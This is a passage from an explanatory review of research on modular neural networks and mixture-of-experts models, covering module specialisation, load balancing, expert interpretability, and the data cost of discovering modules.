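In the simplest version, each example consists of two random numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and a label *c* that identifies the rule. The correct answer is

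*y* = α_c *x*₁ + β_c *x*₂

where each rule has its own α and β. One rule might be 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ and another 0.5*x*₁ + *x*₂. Two harder versions use sequences, and the rule can change from one item to the next. If training matched modules to rules, each rule would have its own module, so the researchers always used as many modules as rules. They compared four kinds of network with roughly equal numbers of parameters:

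- A monolithic network, which takes in the numbers and the label and computes the answer.
- A modular network, in which every module computes both an answer and a confidence score. The final answer is the average of the modules' answers, weighted by confidence.
- A modular network whose weighting depends only on the label, so the two numbers can't influence which module is active.
- A perfectly assigned network, in which the true rule selects the module.

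Given enough capacity, each network in the list can compute anything the networks below it can. The monolithic network could therefore match the perfectly assigned one in principle, and the differences between them come mainly from which solutions training finds.

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. They generated new examples at every training step, so no network could succeed by memorising. The perfectly assigned network performed best most often and learned faster. The ordinary modular network usually outperformed the monolithic one, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better. Perfect assignment helped most when there were many rules, which is also when ordinary training was worst at finding it.

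### Measuring collapse and specialisation

The division of labour can go wrong in two ways. In *collapse*, some modules go unused while others take on several rules. Poor *specialisation* means modules and rules do not match one to one, which can happen even if all modules are used equally.

Mittal and colleagues measure collapse by looking at the least used module. If there are *R* equally common rules and *p*(*m*) is module *m*'s average share of the weighting, then

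collapse = 1 − *R* × (the smallest *p*(*m*))

This is 0 when all modules have equal shares and 1 when at least one module is never active. One of their measures of specialisation uses *mutual information*, written *I*, which is how much knowing the rule reduces our uncertainty about the active module:

specialisation error = 1 − *I*(module; rule) / log *R*

Here 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means that the rule gives no information about the module.

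Suppose there are three rules, and module 1 handles the first, module 2 handles the other two, and module 3 does nothing. The shares are 1/3, 2/3 and 0, so the collapse score is 1 − 3 × 0 = 1. Since the rule completely determines the module, the mutual information is the uncertainty in the shares, ⅓ log 3 + ⅔ log 1.5 = 0.64. The maximum is log 3 = 1.10, so the specialisation error is 1 − 0.64/1.10 = 0.42.

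| Division of labour with three rules | Collapse | Specialisation error |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module has a third of every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module has one rule, one has two, one is idle | 1 | 0.42 |
| Each module has 80% of its own rule and 10% of each other rule | 0 | 0.58 |

In the last two rows, the network with an idle module has a lower specialisation error than the network with a main module for every rule, so both measures are necessary.

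In the trained networks, both problems grew with the number of rules. Weighting by the label alone reduced collapse a little but did not prevent it. This is surprising, because that network only had to learn to send each label to a different module.

The benchmark is less informative about robustness. To test it, the researchers doubled the variance of the inputs, so that larger numbers appeared more often, and changed the length of the sequences. In one task, they trained on sequences of 10 items and tested on lengths from 3 to 30. Perfect assignment helped here too, but Mittal and colleagues say results under these shifts often closely followed those on ordinary data. More importantly, neither shift changes one rule and leaves the others alone, which is the kind of change that separate modules should handle well. The researchers also didn't tune the training settings or test networks that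 switch modules off completely.

### Why training misses the right division

Collapse can start from a small chance difference between modules. Suppose module 1 begins slightly better than module 2 at two different rules. It gets more weight on both, so training improves it more, and module 2 has even less influence and learns even less. Minimizing the training error doesn't prevent this as long as module 1 has enough capacity for both rules.

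Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, found another obstacle that arises even when modules don't compete. They studied linear networks because the whole course of the networks' training has an exact solution.

One example has eight objects, one for each combination of large or small, square or circle, and red or blue. The network receives these three features and an index that identifies the object. It has to output a turn, left or right depending on one of the features, and a memorised routine that is different for every object. The network can choose the correct turn by using the feature or by remembering the turn for each index. Both methods work on the training data, but only the first works for an object with a new index.

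A module that learned only from the features could generalise from as few as three examples, which are enough to work out a linear rule over three features if none of them is redundant. Three randomly chosen objects meet this condition 57% of the time, and four include three such examples 91% of the time. Learning the memorised routines requires seeing all eight objects.

Jarvis and colleagues prove that an undivided network never learns to use the features alone, for any data set of this kind. Gradient descent learns the data as a set of patterns, each of which links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs. Since the index and the feature always occur together, they end up in the same pattern. Their formulas imply that the fraction of the turn that comes from the feature is

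2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + *kr*²)

for *n* features and *k* copies of the index, each with strength *r*. With three features and three copies of strength 1, this is 8/11, or 73%, and the other 27% comes from recognising the object. If the network then met a familiar combination of features with a new index, its output would be only 73% of the right size.

Giving the turns and the routines separate modules does not change this fraction, because the module for turns still receives the index. The fraction reaches 100% only if that module receives only the features. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognise the colour red. If many of the red things in its training images have a Ferrari logo, it may learn to detect Ferraris and then do badly at finding a red ball.

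They also tested a nonlinear network on images of three handwritten digits side by side. It had to identify each digit and, as a separate output, the whole number from 0 to 999. A network with two separate paths, one for each kind of output, identified digits well in new images, but an undivided network did not. Dividing the outputs was enough in this case, perhaps because the images did not come with an index that the digit path could use as a shortcut.

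This is a serious problem for step 2, because the designer has to know in advance which inputs and outputs belong together to get a module that specialises properly. With real data, we usually want the network to discover that grouping itself. The theory does not cover training methods that actively push modules to differ from one another, so it leaves open whether those methods can find the grouping.

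### Making modules compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tried such a method on image classifiers. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, the module with the strongest activations keeps its output, and the others are set to zero. The modules' activations also give each image a probability for each module, *q*, and training adds a penalty:

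average uncertainty of *q* for one image − uncertainty of the average *q* over many images

The first term favours a clear winner for each image, and the second favours equal use of all modules. If every image has a clear winner and each module wins a quarter of the time, the penalty is 0 − log 4 = −1.39. If one module always wins, the penalty is 0 − 0 = 0, and if every image is divided equally among the modules, it is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. The penalty therefore discourages the last two cases, without using the images' class labels.

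The main test used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The last column below gives the mutual information (at most 1.39) between an image's class and its strongest module.

| Network | Accuracy | Information about class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Weights concentrated within modules | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.65 |

Concentrating the weights within modules produced almost no specialisation. Competition led to considerable specialisation but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

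Rossigneux and Haroun then trained a version with the same penalty but with all four modules active. Its modules also specialized in different classes. But when only the winning module was kept at test time, this network did much worse than the one trained with only the winning module active, because its modules had come to depend on each other. A module's specialization in certain inputs is therefore not evidence that it can handle those inputs alone. The modules in RIMs could become dependent on each other too.

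Modules trained alone also worked badly together. In one run, switching on all four modules at test time lowered accuracy from 58.1% to 53.5%. With two layers divided this way, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 36.2%. Each module could work without the others but had not learned to ignore them when they were active.

The ablation results are more mixed. Removing one module from the second layer lowered accuracy by an average of 22 points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11 points on the rest. But the same test on an ordinary network, arbitrarily divided into four, gave drops of 32 and 22 points, almost the same difference. The benefit of competition was much clearer in the third layer, where removing a module lowered accuracy by 27 points on its own classes and 9 on the others, compared with 20 and 13 in the ordinary network.

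They also compared their method with a trained router, the usual way to choose modules in large language models. The two did about equally well with four modules, but with 16, the competing modules reached 56.8% accuracy and the router 51.0%. The router's choices also carried less information about the class in that case. These were small networks with only a few divided layers, so the result may not hold in a large language model.

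### How routers assign tokens to experts

Mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few experts, are by far the largest use of modules. To score the experts, the router multiplies the model's internal representation of the token, *x*, by a table of weights. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities *p*ᵢ, and the layer's output is

Σ *p*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and the sum includes only the chosen experts.

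Without some correction, training tends to collapse onto a few experts. Developers therefore usually add a *load-balancing loss*, such as

*n* Σ *f*ᵢ*P*ᵢ

where *n* is the number of experts, *f*ᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and one expert per token, perfectly even use gives 4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 1. If every token goes to the same expert with probability 1, the loss is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4.

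A load-balancing loss prevents experts from going unused, but it can also prevent them from specialising. Suppose a batch contains only two documents, both about chemistry. To lower the loss on that batch, the router has to spread the chemistry tokens over all the experts. If it does this in every batch, no expert can specialise in chemistry. The problem is smaller if the loss covers many documents at once, because chemistry tokens can then go to some experts while law tokens go to others.

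Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They prove, in a simplified model, that load balancing makes the router ignore whatever all the tokens have in common, which in a small batch may include the topic. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) cites evidence that experts specialise quite early in training, and that they specialise more when load balancing covers the whole batch instead of small parts of it.

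### What experts specialise in

Most recent studies find that experts do not each handle one broad subject, such as law or biology, but the studies disagree about what experts do instead.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts specialise in narrow tasks. In OLMoE, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, one expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another completes the rules of role-playing games, for example by linking "DR" with "Damage Reduction". Some experts have a broader subject, such as patents and legal documents, but Herbst and colleagues found that the model sorts text much more finely than by subject, especially in late layers.

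They also found that neurons inside experts tend to have clearer meanings. For each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code, they looked for the single neuron that best identified it. These neurons were more accurate in mixtures of experts than in dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, especially when the mixture used only a small fraction of its experts for each token. The comparison somewhat favours the experts because it tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting.

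In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models use the same few experts heavily across subjects. They tested three models on exam questions from nine areas, including mathematics, law and medicine. In the layers they describe in detail, two to five experts ranked near the top in nearly every area and received 30% to 70% of the router's total weight. They call such a group a "standing committee". Its members often handled words like "the" and "which", while technical terms went to various other experts.

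Disabling the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced the share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. This shows that the committee matters, but removing the experts with most of the weight would probably do a lot of damage whatever their function, and the researchers did not compare it with removing other experts. They also recorded the routing mainly at the last token of each question. Exam questions often end in similar ways, so this may make the experts for different subjects look more alike than they are.

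The evidence for specialization by language is more encouraging. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares how much weight routers give each expert on Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen model, 56% of experts received measurably more weight on one language than on the other, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. But an expert that receives more weight on Hebrew may still do several unrelated things, in Hebrew or in other languages.

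In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) directly tested whether an expert's jobs are related. They used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that re-express a model's activations using a few features from a list of many thousands. Each feature tends to have a recognisable meaning. For every expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and they sorted the descriptions of all the features into about 50 groups by meaning.

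An expert's 20 features would all fall into one group if it had a single subject, and into about 16.6 groups if they were selected at random. The average was 10.8 groups in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. So an expert's features are more closely related than randomly selected ones, but still cover many subjects. For example, one expert responded to both "spices and herbs" and instructions in the C programming language, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

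Lasy and colleagues see this as superposition at the level of experts. A model covers far more subjects than it has experts, so each expert must handle several. Text about spices rarely contains C code, so they can share an expert with little interference. Two closely related subjects would often appear together and interfere more. Load balancing over small batches also leads each expert to handle several subjects, since it spreads the tokens of one subject over many experts.

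This explanation is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' finding about neurons. An expert could have one easily understood neuron for spices and another for C code, even though the two topics are unrelated. *RouterInterp* makes this distinction when discussing earlier work on toy models. One such paper, *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), found that toy mixtures of experts represent features more cleanly than dense networks with similar training error. Their experts specialised in coherent sets of features only when the initial weights favoured it.

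The case for editing a model one expert at a time is weaker when unrelated subjects share experts. Disabling an expert to change the model's answers about medical conditions would probably also harm its answers about electronics. Some targeted changes still work. Lasy and colleagues cite studies in which researchers switched a model's refusals of unsafe requests on and off through a small set of experts, or removed half of the experts and kept most of the model's ability to write code. They point out that these results show that an expert takes part in a behaviour, but not what else it does.

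### Whether one description fits an expert

Herbst and colleagues also used a language model to write a one-sentence description of each of several hundred experts, based on texts in which the expert had its largest effect. A second language model then used the description to identify which of 20 new examples fitted it, half of them from texts where the expert was active. The researchers scored its answers using *F1*, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of active cases found). Most experts scored above 0.8 out of 1, which suggests that a single sentence describes them well.

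Another check of the descriptions used sentences written to activate particular experts. For example, "the elephant in the" should activate an expert that helps complete familiar phrases. The intended expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. The 80% figure is weak evidence by itself, because OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts for each token and would leave out a randomly chosen expert about 88% of the time.

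*RouterInterp* reports much lower scores for the same kind of description, 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. Its own method builds a longer description from up to 45 features per expert, and scores 0.49 and 0.60 on those models. Listing the tokens that most often go to an expert scores 0.30 and 0.34.

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups tested the descriptions. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive examples, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 active and 85 inactive examples for each expert, because a real expert is inactive on most tokens. Answering "active" every time gives an F1 of 0.67 on the even split but only 0.26 on the 15/85 split. On gpt-oss-20b, one version of the *RouterInterp* descriptions had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. By a rough calculation, these descriptions wrongly matched about 13% of inactive examples, so their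 F1 on an even split would have been about 0.72 instead of 0.49.

The choice of examples also matters. Herbst and colleagues tested their descriptions on texts where the expert had an especially strong effect, while Lasy and colleagues used any text with a token that the router sent to the expert. A description of an expert's strongest activity may be accurate and still miss most of what the expert does. For 19% of the experts in OLMoE, descriptions written with Herbst and colleagues' method were so narrow that they scored zero in the *RouterInterp* test.

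The *RouterInterp* test is closer to what a person would need to predict an expert's behaviour in ordinary use. By that standard, the best current descriptions are informative but unreliable. On gpt-oss-20b, more than half of their positive predictions are wrong. The descriptions also usually list several separate subjects, so they don't reduce an expert to a single job.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick doubt that studying experts is any easier than studying the rest of the model. The router's scores are a linear function of a token's internal representation, so tokens with similar representations must go to similar experts. To explain why the router groups certain tokens, we therefore have to explain why the model represents them similarly, which researchers have not worked out for dense models either. In one of their tests, different models answering the same mathematics question overlapped by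 about 60% in the experts they used, no more than for completely different questions.

### Designing experts that can be separated

The results so far concern models built for efficiency. A few groups have instead designed mixtures of experts to be interpretable or easy to take apart.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, a model with sparse activations inside each expert and a router that prefers the experts with the sparsest activations. The model was tested on chess and ordinary text. It was easier to interpret than features from sparse autoencoders, and it predicted text better than GPT-2. GPT-2 is a weak baseline because it dates from 2019, so we can't tell from this result how much performance a modern model would lose with this design. Other researchers have made routing more interpretable by using very many experts,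 but Lasy and colleagues note that one such approach needs more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation.

In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) tried to train groups of experts that work without the rest. They reasoned that tokens in the same document should share experts because they usually share a subject. For each training document, the router averages each expert's probability over all the tokens and selects a pool of experts with the highest averages. It must then choose every token's experts from this pool. For example, the pool might contain 32 of 128 experts, with eight active for each token. Nobody has to label the subjects, whereas in FlexOlmo each data owner decides what an expert will learn.

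Load balancing had to cover many documents at once, because balancing over a few documents pushed tokens out of their document's pool and made training unstable. The researchers also had to vary the pool size at random, because with a fixed size the model worked badly with groups of any other size.

The researchers trained EMO and a standard mixture of experts on the same trillion tokens. Each model had 14 billion parameters and used one billion of them for each token. The researchers then chose the most relevant experts for each exam subject and deleted the others. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and the standard model lost about 10. With an eighth left, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. The full standard model scores 42% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25% right, so losing 15 points would leave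 it little better than guessing. A single worked example from a subject was enough to choose a good group of experts for EMO.

The remaining experts kept working after the researchers deleted seven eighths of them, which is strong evidence that removing some experts does little damage to the others. The groups of experts also corresponded to recognisable subjects such as mathematics and computer code, while the standard model's experts tended to respond to features such as prepositions and punctuation.

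The price was a small loss of accuracy in the full model. Wang, Bhagia and Min describe the two full models as matching, but EMO scored slightly lower on four of the five sets of tests:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

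In EMO, the units that specialise are groups of experts. An eighth of the model still contains 16 experts in every layer, and a group can have a clear subject even if no single expert in it does. As in FlexOlmo, all the groups also depend on shared parts, which in EMO are the attention layers and one always-active expert.

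## How much data modular networks need

One argument for modules is that they reduce the data a network needs. Suppose an output depends on eight inputs, each of which can take ten values. There are 10⁸, or 100 million, combinations of inputs. But if the output is the sum of eight functions, one for each input, there are only 8 × 10 = 80 values to learn, and each training example involves eight of them.

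A network can benefit from this only if its designer builds it as a sum of eight parts, or if it learns during training that the output is such a sum. Learning that structure can take far more data than learning the eight functions would.

### What the right modules save

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, calculate the saving for neural networks. If *D* is the number of input dimensions, their target is a sum of *k* functions:

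*y*(*x*) = (1/√*k*) Σⱼ *y*ⱼ(*U*ⱼ*x*)

Each function receives only *U*ⱼ*x*, a *projection* of the input that consists of *b* weighted sums of the *D* inputs. If *b* is 1, for example, one function might depend on 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ and nothing else. The modular network has the same form, with modules in place of the functions. The theory makes four main assumptions:

- The network's output is a linear function of its parameters. This is false for real networks, but it often predicts how well they do on new data.
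- The features that the network computes from its input behave like independent random numbers.
- Training finds the smallest weights that fit the data as closely as possible.
- The target really is a sum of this kind, and *b* does not grow with *D*.

Suppose there is one output, and the number of training examples, *n*, is larger than the number of parameters, *p*. The expected error on new data is then

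error = *V* × (1 + *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1))

where *V* is the part of the target's variation that *p* parameters cannot capture. With 100 parameters, the factor in brackets is 2 for 201 examples and 1.1 for 1,101 examples, whatever the dimension. The dimension matters only through *V*, which for a monolithic network is

*V* = *c*(*p* + 1)^(−1/Ω^*D*)

Here *c* is the total variation, and Ω is a constant that Boopathy and colleagues estimated at 1.57 from their experiments. With 1,000 parameters, *V* is 1.2% of *c* for one input, 48% for five and 89% for nine. In a modular network, *b* replaces *D* in this formula, so if *b* is 1, *V* stays at the one-input level however many inputs the task has.

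For monolithic networks, the theory predicts that the number of examples needed to reach a given error grows exponentially with *D*. Boopathy and colleagues describe the number for modular networks as constant, but this holds only for a network of fixed size. Their proof assumes that the number of parameters, *p*, is larger than *D* × *b*, and the error is independent of *D* only if the number of examples, *n*, is larger than *p*. As *D* increases, *p* and *n* therefore eventually have to grow too, but only in proportion to *D*. If *n* is smaller than *p*, the modular network's error also rises linearly with *D*.

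Adding up the modules' outputs also restricts what a network can learn. Suppose the network has to output 1 if two switches are in the same position and 0 otherwise, and each module sees one switch. The outputs for "both on" and "both off" should add up to 2, and the outputs for the two mixed positions should add up to 0. But both totals include each module's output for "on" once and for "off" once, so they must be equal, and the network can't learn the task. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) makes the general point that a model which adds one value per component generalises perfectly on tasks where the correct output is such a sum, but can't even fit the training data on other tasks. A single module that sees both switches can solve the problem, but then someone has to know that both switches should go to the same module.

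### Matching modules to their inputs

Gradient descent often fails to give each module the right projection. Boopathy and colleagues therefore choose the projections in a separate step before ordinary training. They look for a projection that lets a module fit the data with small weights, by minimising

*y*ᵀ**K**⁻¹*y*

where *y* lists the training outputs and **K** is a table of how similar each pair of training inputs looks through the projection.

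Suppose two examples have outputs 1 and −1. If they look almost the same through a projection, with a similarity of 0.9, the quantity is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If they look completely different, with a similarity of 0, it is 2. When both outputs are 1, a similarity of 0.9 is better than 0 because it lowers the quantity from 2 to 2/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.05. The rule therefore favours projections through which examples look alike when their outputs are alike.

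The researchers repeat this search from a new random start for each module, then train the whole network as usual. Two modules can end up with the same projection. In the first experiment, the networks did best with many spare modules, five for every function in the target.

In that experiment, each function was a sum of sine waves along one projection, and the number of inputs ranged from two to nine. The network with matched modules needed the fewest examples to reach a given level of error. But without the matching step, the modular network did worse than the monolithic one, even though it had the right form for the task.

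In a harder version with five inputs, each function depended on the input's distance from some point. The average errors were 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for the ordinary modular network and 0.39 for the matched one. Both modular networks clearly did better than the monolithic one, but the difference between the two is about the size of its standard error, so it may be due to chance.

The second main task, Compositional CIFAR-10, joins several small photographs into one long list of pixel values, and the network has to classify each photograph into one of ten classes. The table shows the percentage of photographs it classified correctly when each input contained six, compared with 10% for guessing.

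| Network | Standard test | New combinations of classes | Noise of size 1 in training | Noise of size 3 in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 42.9 | 42.6 | 39.5 | 31.8 |
| Modular | 45.7 | 45.3 | 43.1 | 34.7 |
| Modular, matched | 50.5 | 49.9 | 47.0 | 34.7 |

On combinations of classes that never occurred in training, all three networks lost less than one point of accuracy compared with the standard test, so the monolithic network coped with new combinations about as well as the others. The matched network was the most accurate on these combinations, but the advantage of the modules was higher accuracy in general.

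They did not improve robustness to noise either. Adding noise of size 3 to the training images lowered the matched network's score by 16 points and the other two networks' scores by about 11 each, which eliminated the benefit of matching.

The two networks also differed in both modularity and weight sharing. All the modules in this task had the same weights and differed only in which part of the input they read. Every photograph therefore helped to train one shared classifier, whereas the monolithic network had to learn to recognise a cat separately in each of the six positions. Weight sharing may explain much of the gain.

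Boopathy and colleagues acknowledge that their networks still needed more data as the dimension rose, contrary to the theory. They attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks with many inputs.

### Noise that separates a network

Qian and colleagues looked for a way to get a network to form modules without building them in. Their main task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different random function of one input. The network had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 units each.

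During training, they added noise to every unit, with variance proportional to |*h*|^α, where *h* is the unit's activation. If α is 0, the noise has a fixed size. If α is 1, the noise grows with activation roughly as in many brain cells, and if α is 2, its standard deviation is proportional to the activation. With α = 0 the network's weights stayed mixed, but with α = 1 or 2 they split into four separate groups, one for each input.

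The reason is that noise in a unit reaches the next layer through the unit's outgoing weights. A weight *w* turns noise with variance σ²|*h*|^α into an error with variance *w*²σ²|*h*|^α. For a single hidden layer, the total extra error is

σ² Σ *w*²|*h*|^α

When α is 0, only the sum of the squared weights is left. This is ordinary weight decay, also called an L2 penalty. It sometimes penalizes a mixed solution no more than a separate one, as in the earlier example with weights of size 0.71.

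When α is 2, Σ*w*²*h*² can be larger for the mixed solution. Suppose the same two networks pass on *x*₁ and *x*₂ through two hidden units, and both inputs vary evenly between 0 and 1. If the units turn negative sums into zero, they can carry *x*₁ and *x*₂ directly. But a unit can't carry 0.71(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is negative half the time, unless the network first adds a constant of 0.71. The constant makes the activation larger, so the average Σ*w*²*h*² is 0.67 for the separate solution and 1.17 for the mixed one.

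Linear units can be negative, so they don't need the constant, and both solutions have the same cost. So in Qian and colleagues' experiments, a linear network stayed mixed even with α = 2. Separation was also weaker with units whose activation levels off for large inputs.

Strong noise separated the network more but made its answers less accurate. The researchers replaced the noise with a penalty, Σ*w*²*h*² summed over the layers, which they added to the training error. This also produced modules. A penalty on activations alone separated the inputs too, but left some units permanently inactive. The combined penalty avoids this because it hardly affects a unit with very small outgoing weights, so the unit can become active again.

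Sparse weights alone don't guarantee separate modules. In a simple linear network, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (the kind Shi and colleagues used) set many weights to zero but didn't divide the network into modules.

A network trained with the new penalty can also blend inputs where the task requires it. In one variant of the task, two of the inputs had to be blended before the network applied the functions. The trained network blended them in its first layer and then kept four separate paths. When the blending had to come after the functions, it kept the paths separate until the last layer.

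To test robustness, the researchers trained networks without noise and then added noise proportional to activation. With enough training data, networks with the new penalty did better than networks with weight decay. The advantage appeared at about the same amount of data as the modules did, which suggests that the modules helped by removing unwanted terms that cancel out only when there is no noise. But the penalty estimates the damage this kind of noise does, so it might have reduced the damage even without modules. The test is also weak evidence about robustness to distribution shift, which may not resemble noise.

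### The cost of finding modules

To discover that an output depends only on *x*₁, a network needs evidence that changing the other inputs leaves it the same. Qian and colleagues estimate how many random examples this takes. At any point, the output has *D* slopes, one for each input, and all but one of them should be zero. Comparing the point with a nearby example gives one equation:

Δ*y* ≈ slope₁ × Δ*x*₁ + … + slope_D × Δ*x*_D

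There are *D* unknown slopes, so it takes about *D* nearby examples to work them out. "Nearby" means close enough that the function is almost straight in between. Suppose an example has to fall within a stretch that covers 1/*m* of each input's range. A random example does so for one input with probability 1/*m*, and for all *D* inputs with probability 1/*m*^*D*. To expect *D* nearby examples, we therefore need a total of about

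*N* ≈ *D* × *m*^*D*

Curvature in the function raises this by some further factor. Without that factor, and with *m* = 5, the formula gives:

| Inputs | Examples needed to discover the modules |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 2,500 |
| 8 | about 3.1 million |

A designer who already knew which input each output depends on would need only about *m* examples, or 5, in all three cases, because each example gives one point on every function.

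In the experiments, the amount of data needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs, as estimated. The penalty steers training toward a modular solution when the data support one, but it does not reduce the amount of data needed. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to save data by letting a network find its own modules, because finding them takes the exponential amount of data that modules were meant to avoid.

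The estimate assumes a learner that is prepared for almost any function and gets random examples. A learner that can choose its examples can need far fewer. With eight inputs, for instance, it can measure every slope at a point from nine examples, one at the point itself and eight that each change one input slightly. These don't prove that the slopes are the same elsewhere, but they are far more informative than nine random examples. So if only a few things in the data change at a time, as the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis predicts, finding modules may take far fewer examples than the table suggests.

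The data needed to discover modules is also easier to justify if many later tasks can use them. Qian and colleagues suggest that brains work this way, with modules that evolution discovered over a very long time and that each animal inherits.

### Trained on two quadrants, tested on the other two

Qian and colleagues next studied what a network gains if it starts with the right modules. They trained networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs:

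*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = exp(−2(*x*₁² + *x*₂²))

The training examples came only from the two quadrants where *x*₁ and *x*₂ have the same sign, within a circle of radius 1. The test examples came from the other two quadrants. Each input took both positive and negative values in training, so only the combinations of signs were new in the test. The ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called *compositional generalisation*.

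Each modular network had a separate module for each input, followed by shared layers that combined the modules' outputs. Most of these networks did as well in the new quadrants as in the old ones. A fully connected network did much worse in the new quadrants. So did a network that resembled the modular one and had the same narrow channels in later layers, but whose first hidden layer received both inputs. All three used ordinary weight decay.

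The modules' outputs show why the modular network succeeded. Each module had learned to square its input, up to scale and an added constant, and the shared layers turned the sum of the squares into the bell shape. Since (−0.5)² is the same whatever the other input is, the network could handle (0.5, −0.5) without having seen that combination. The same design worked when the researchers replaced the bell with functions built from random waves and tested the networks on randomly chosen regions.

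In 2 or 3 of 20 training runs, however, the modular network learned a different function that was also correct on the training data. In a simple version of this solution, each module squares its input but keeps the original sign, so −0.5 becomes −0.25. The shared layers then ignore the sign of the total:

| Input | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, output 0.37 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, output 0.37 |
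| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, output 0.37 | −0.25 − 0.25 = −0.5, output 0.37 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, output 0.37 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, output 1.00 |

In the training quadrants, the two signed squares always have the same sign, so the total has the right size. In the new quadrants they partly or completely cancel, which creates a ridge of high values where there should be none. Both solutions have the same training error. Which one a network finds depends on its starting weights and the training method.

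Qian and colleagues left out the five highest and five lowest errors when they averaged over the 20 runs, so these failures don't affect the averages. This is a fair way to describe the typical run, but a 10% to 15% chance of a large and invisible error matters a good deal to someone who has to rely on a single network. Giving each input its own module rules out many wrong solutions, but it did not rule out all of them here.

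The researchers also checked whether the modules did their intended work. In another experiment with four functions, the shared layers could have computed everything while the modules just passed on their inputs. When each module had only one layer, the shared layers did some of the work. When each had two or more, the modules learned most of the functions almost completely by themselves. This helps interpretability because a researcher would know where to look for each function, at least in networks this small.

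### Why separate inputs are not enough

Many researchers have hoped to get compositional generalisation by giving a network *disentangled* inputs, in which separate neurons represent each factor. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian et al., 2025) tested this with a network that had to draw a blurred spot at a given position. One group of input neurons encoded the horizontal position and another encoded the vertical position. The training pictures included every horizontal and every vertical position, but none had a spot in a central square.

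When given coordinates in the missing region, the network usually drew several spots in the wrong places. It had combined memorised pictures that each shared one coordinate with the requested spot. The two coordinates were perfectly separate in the input, but later layers had mixed them. This agrees with the results on the bell-shaped function, where all three networks received *x*₁ and *x*₂ separately and only the one that kept them apart for longer did well.

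Liang and colleagues found two remedies. One gives each horizontal or vertical position its own small picture inside the network and adds a penalty that favours simple patterns in those pictures. The patterns became stripes, and the network could place spots in the missing region. Without the penalty, the design did not work well, which is another case where training failed to use a suitable structure.

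The other remedy changed only the data, adding pictures of single stripes, each showing only one coordinate. A network that had seen only stripes drew a cross when given both coordinates, and a small number of spots taught it to keep just the point where the stripes meet. For a picture *N* pixels wide, this took about 9*N* training pictures in total, or 270 for a width of 30. With spots alone, the number needed to reach 90% accuracy grew roughly as *N*³, so doubling the width required about eight times as many pictures, compared with twice as many when stripes were included.

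The stripes show how much less data a network can need when one factor appears at a time. But the designer had to know the factors to draw the stripes, and both remedies have so far been tested only on a toy problem. The three studies by Boopathy, Qian, Liang and their colleagues all came from Ila Fiete's group at MIT, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Generalising without built-in modules

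Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, ask when training can recover the modules behind a set of tasks. They use a *hypernetwork*, a network that produces the weights of another network. Each task combines a few modules from a fixed collection by adding up their weights. They prove that, with unlimited data, a hypernetwork can recover the modules without seeing an exponential number of combinations. In experiments with limited data, modular networks generalised to new combinations, unlike monolithic ones.

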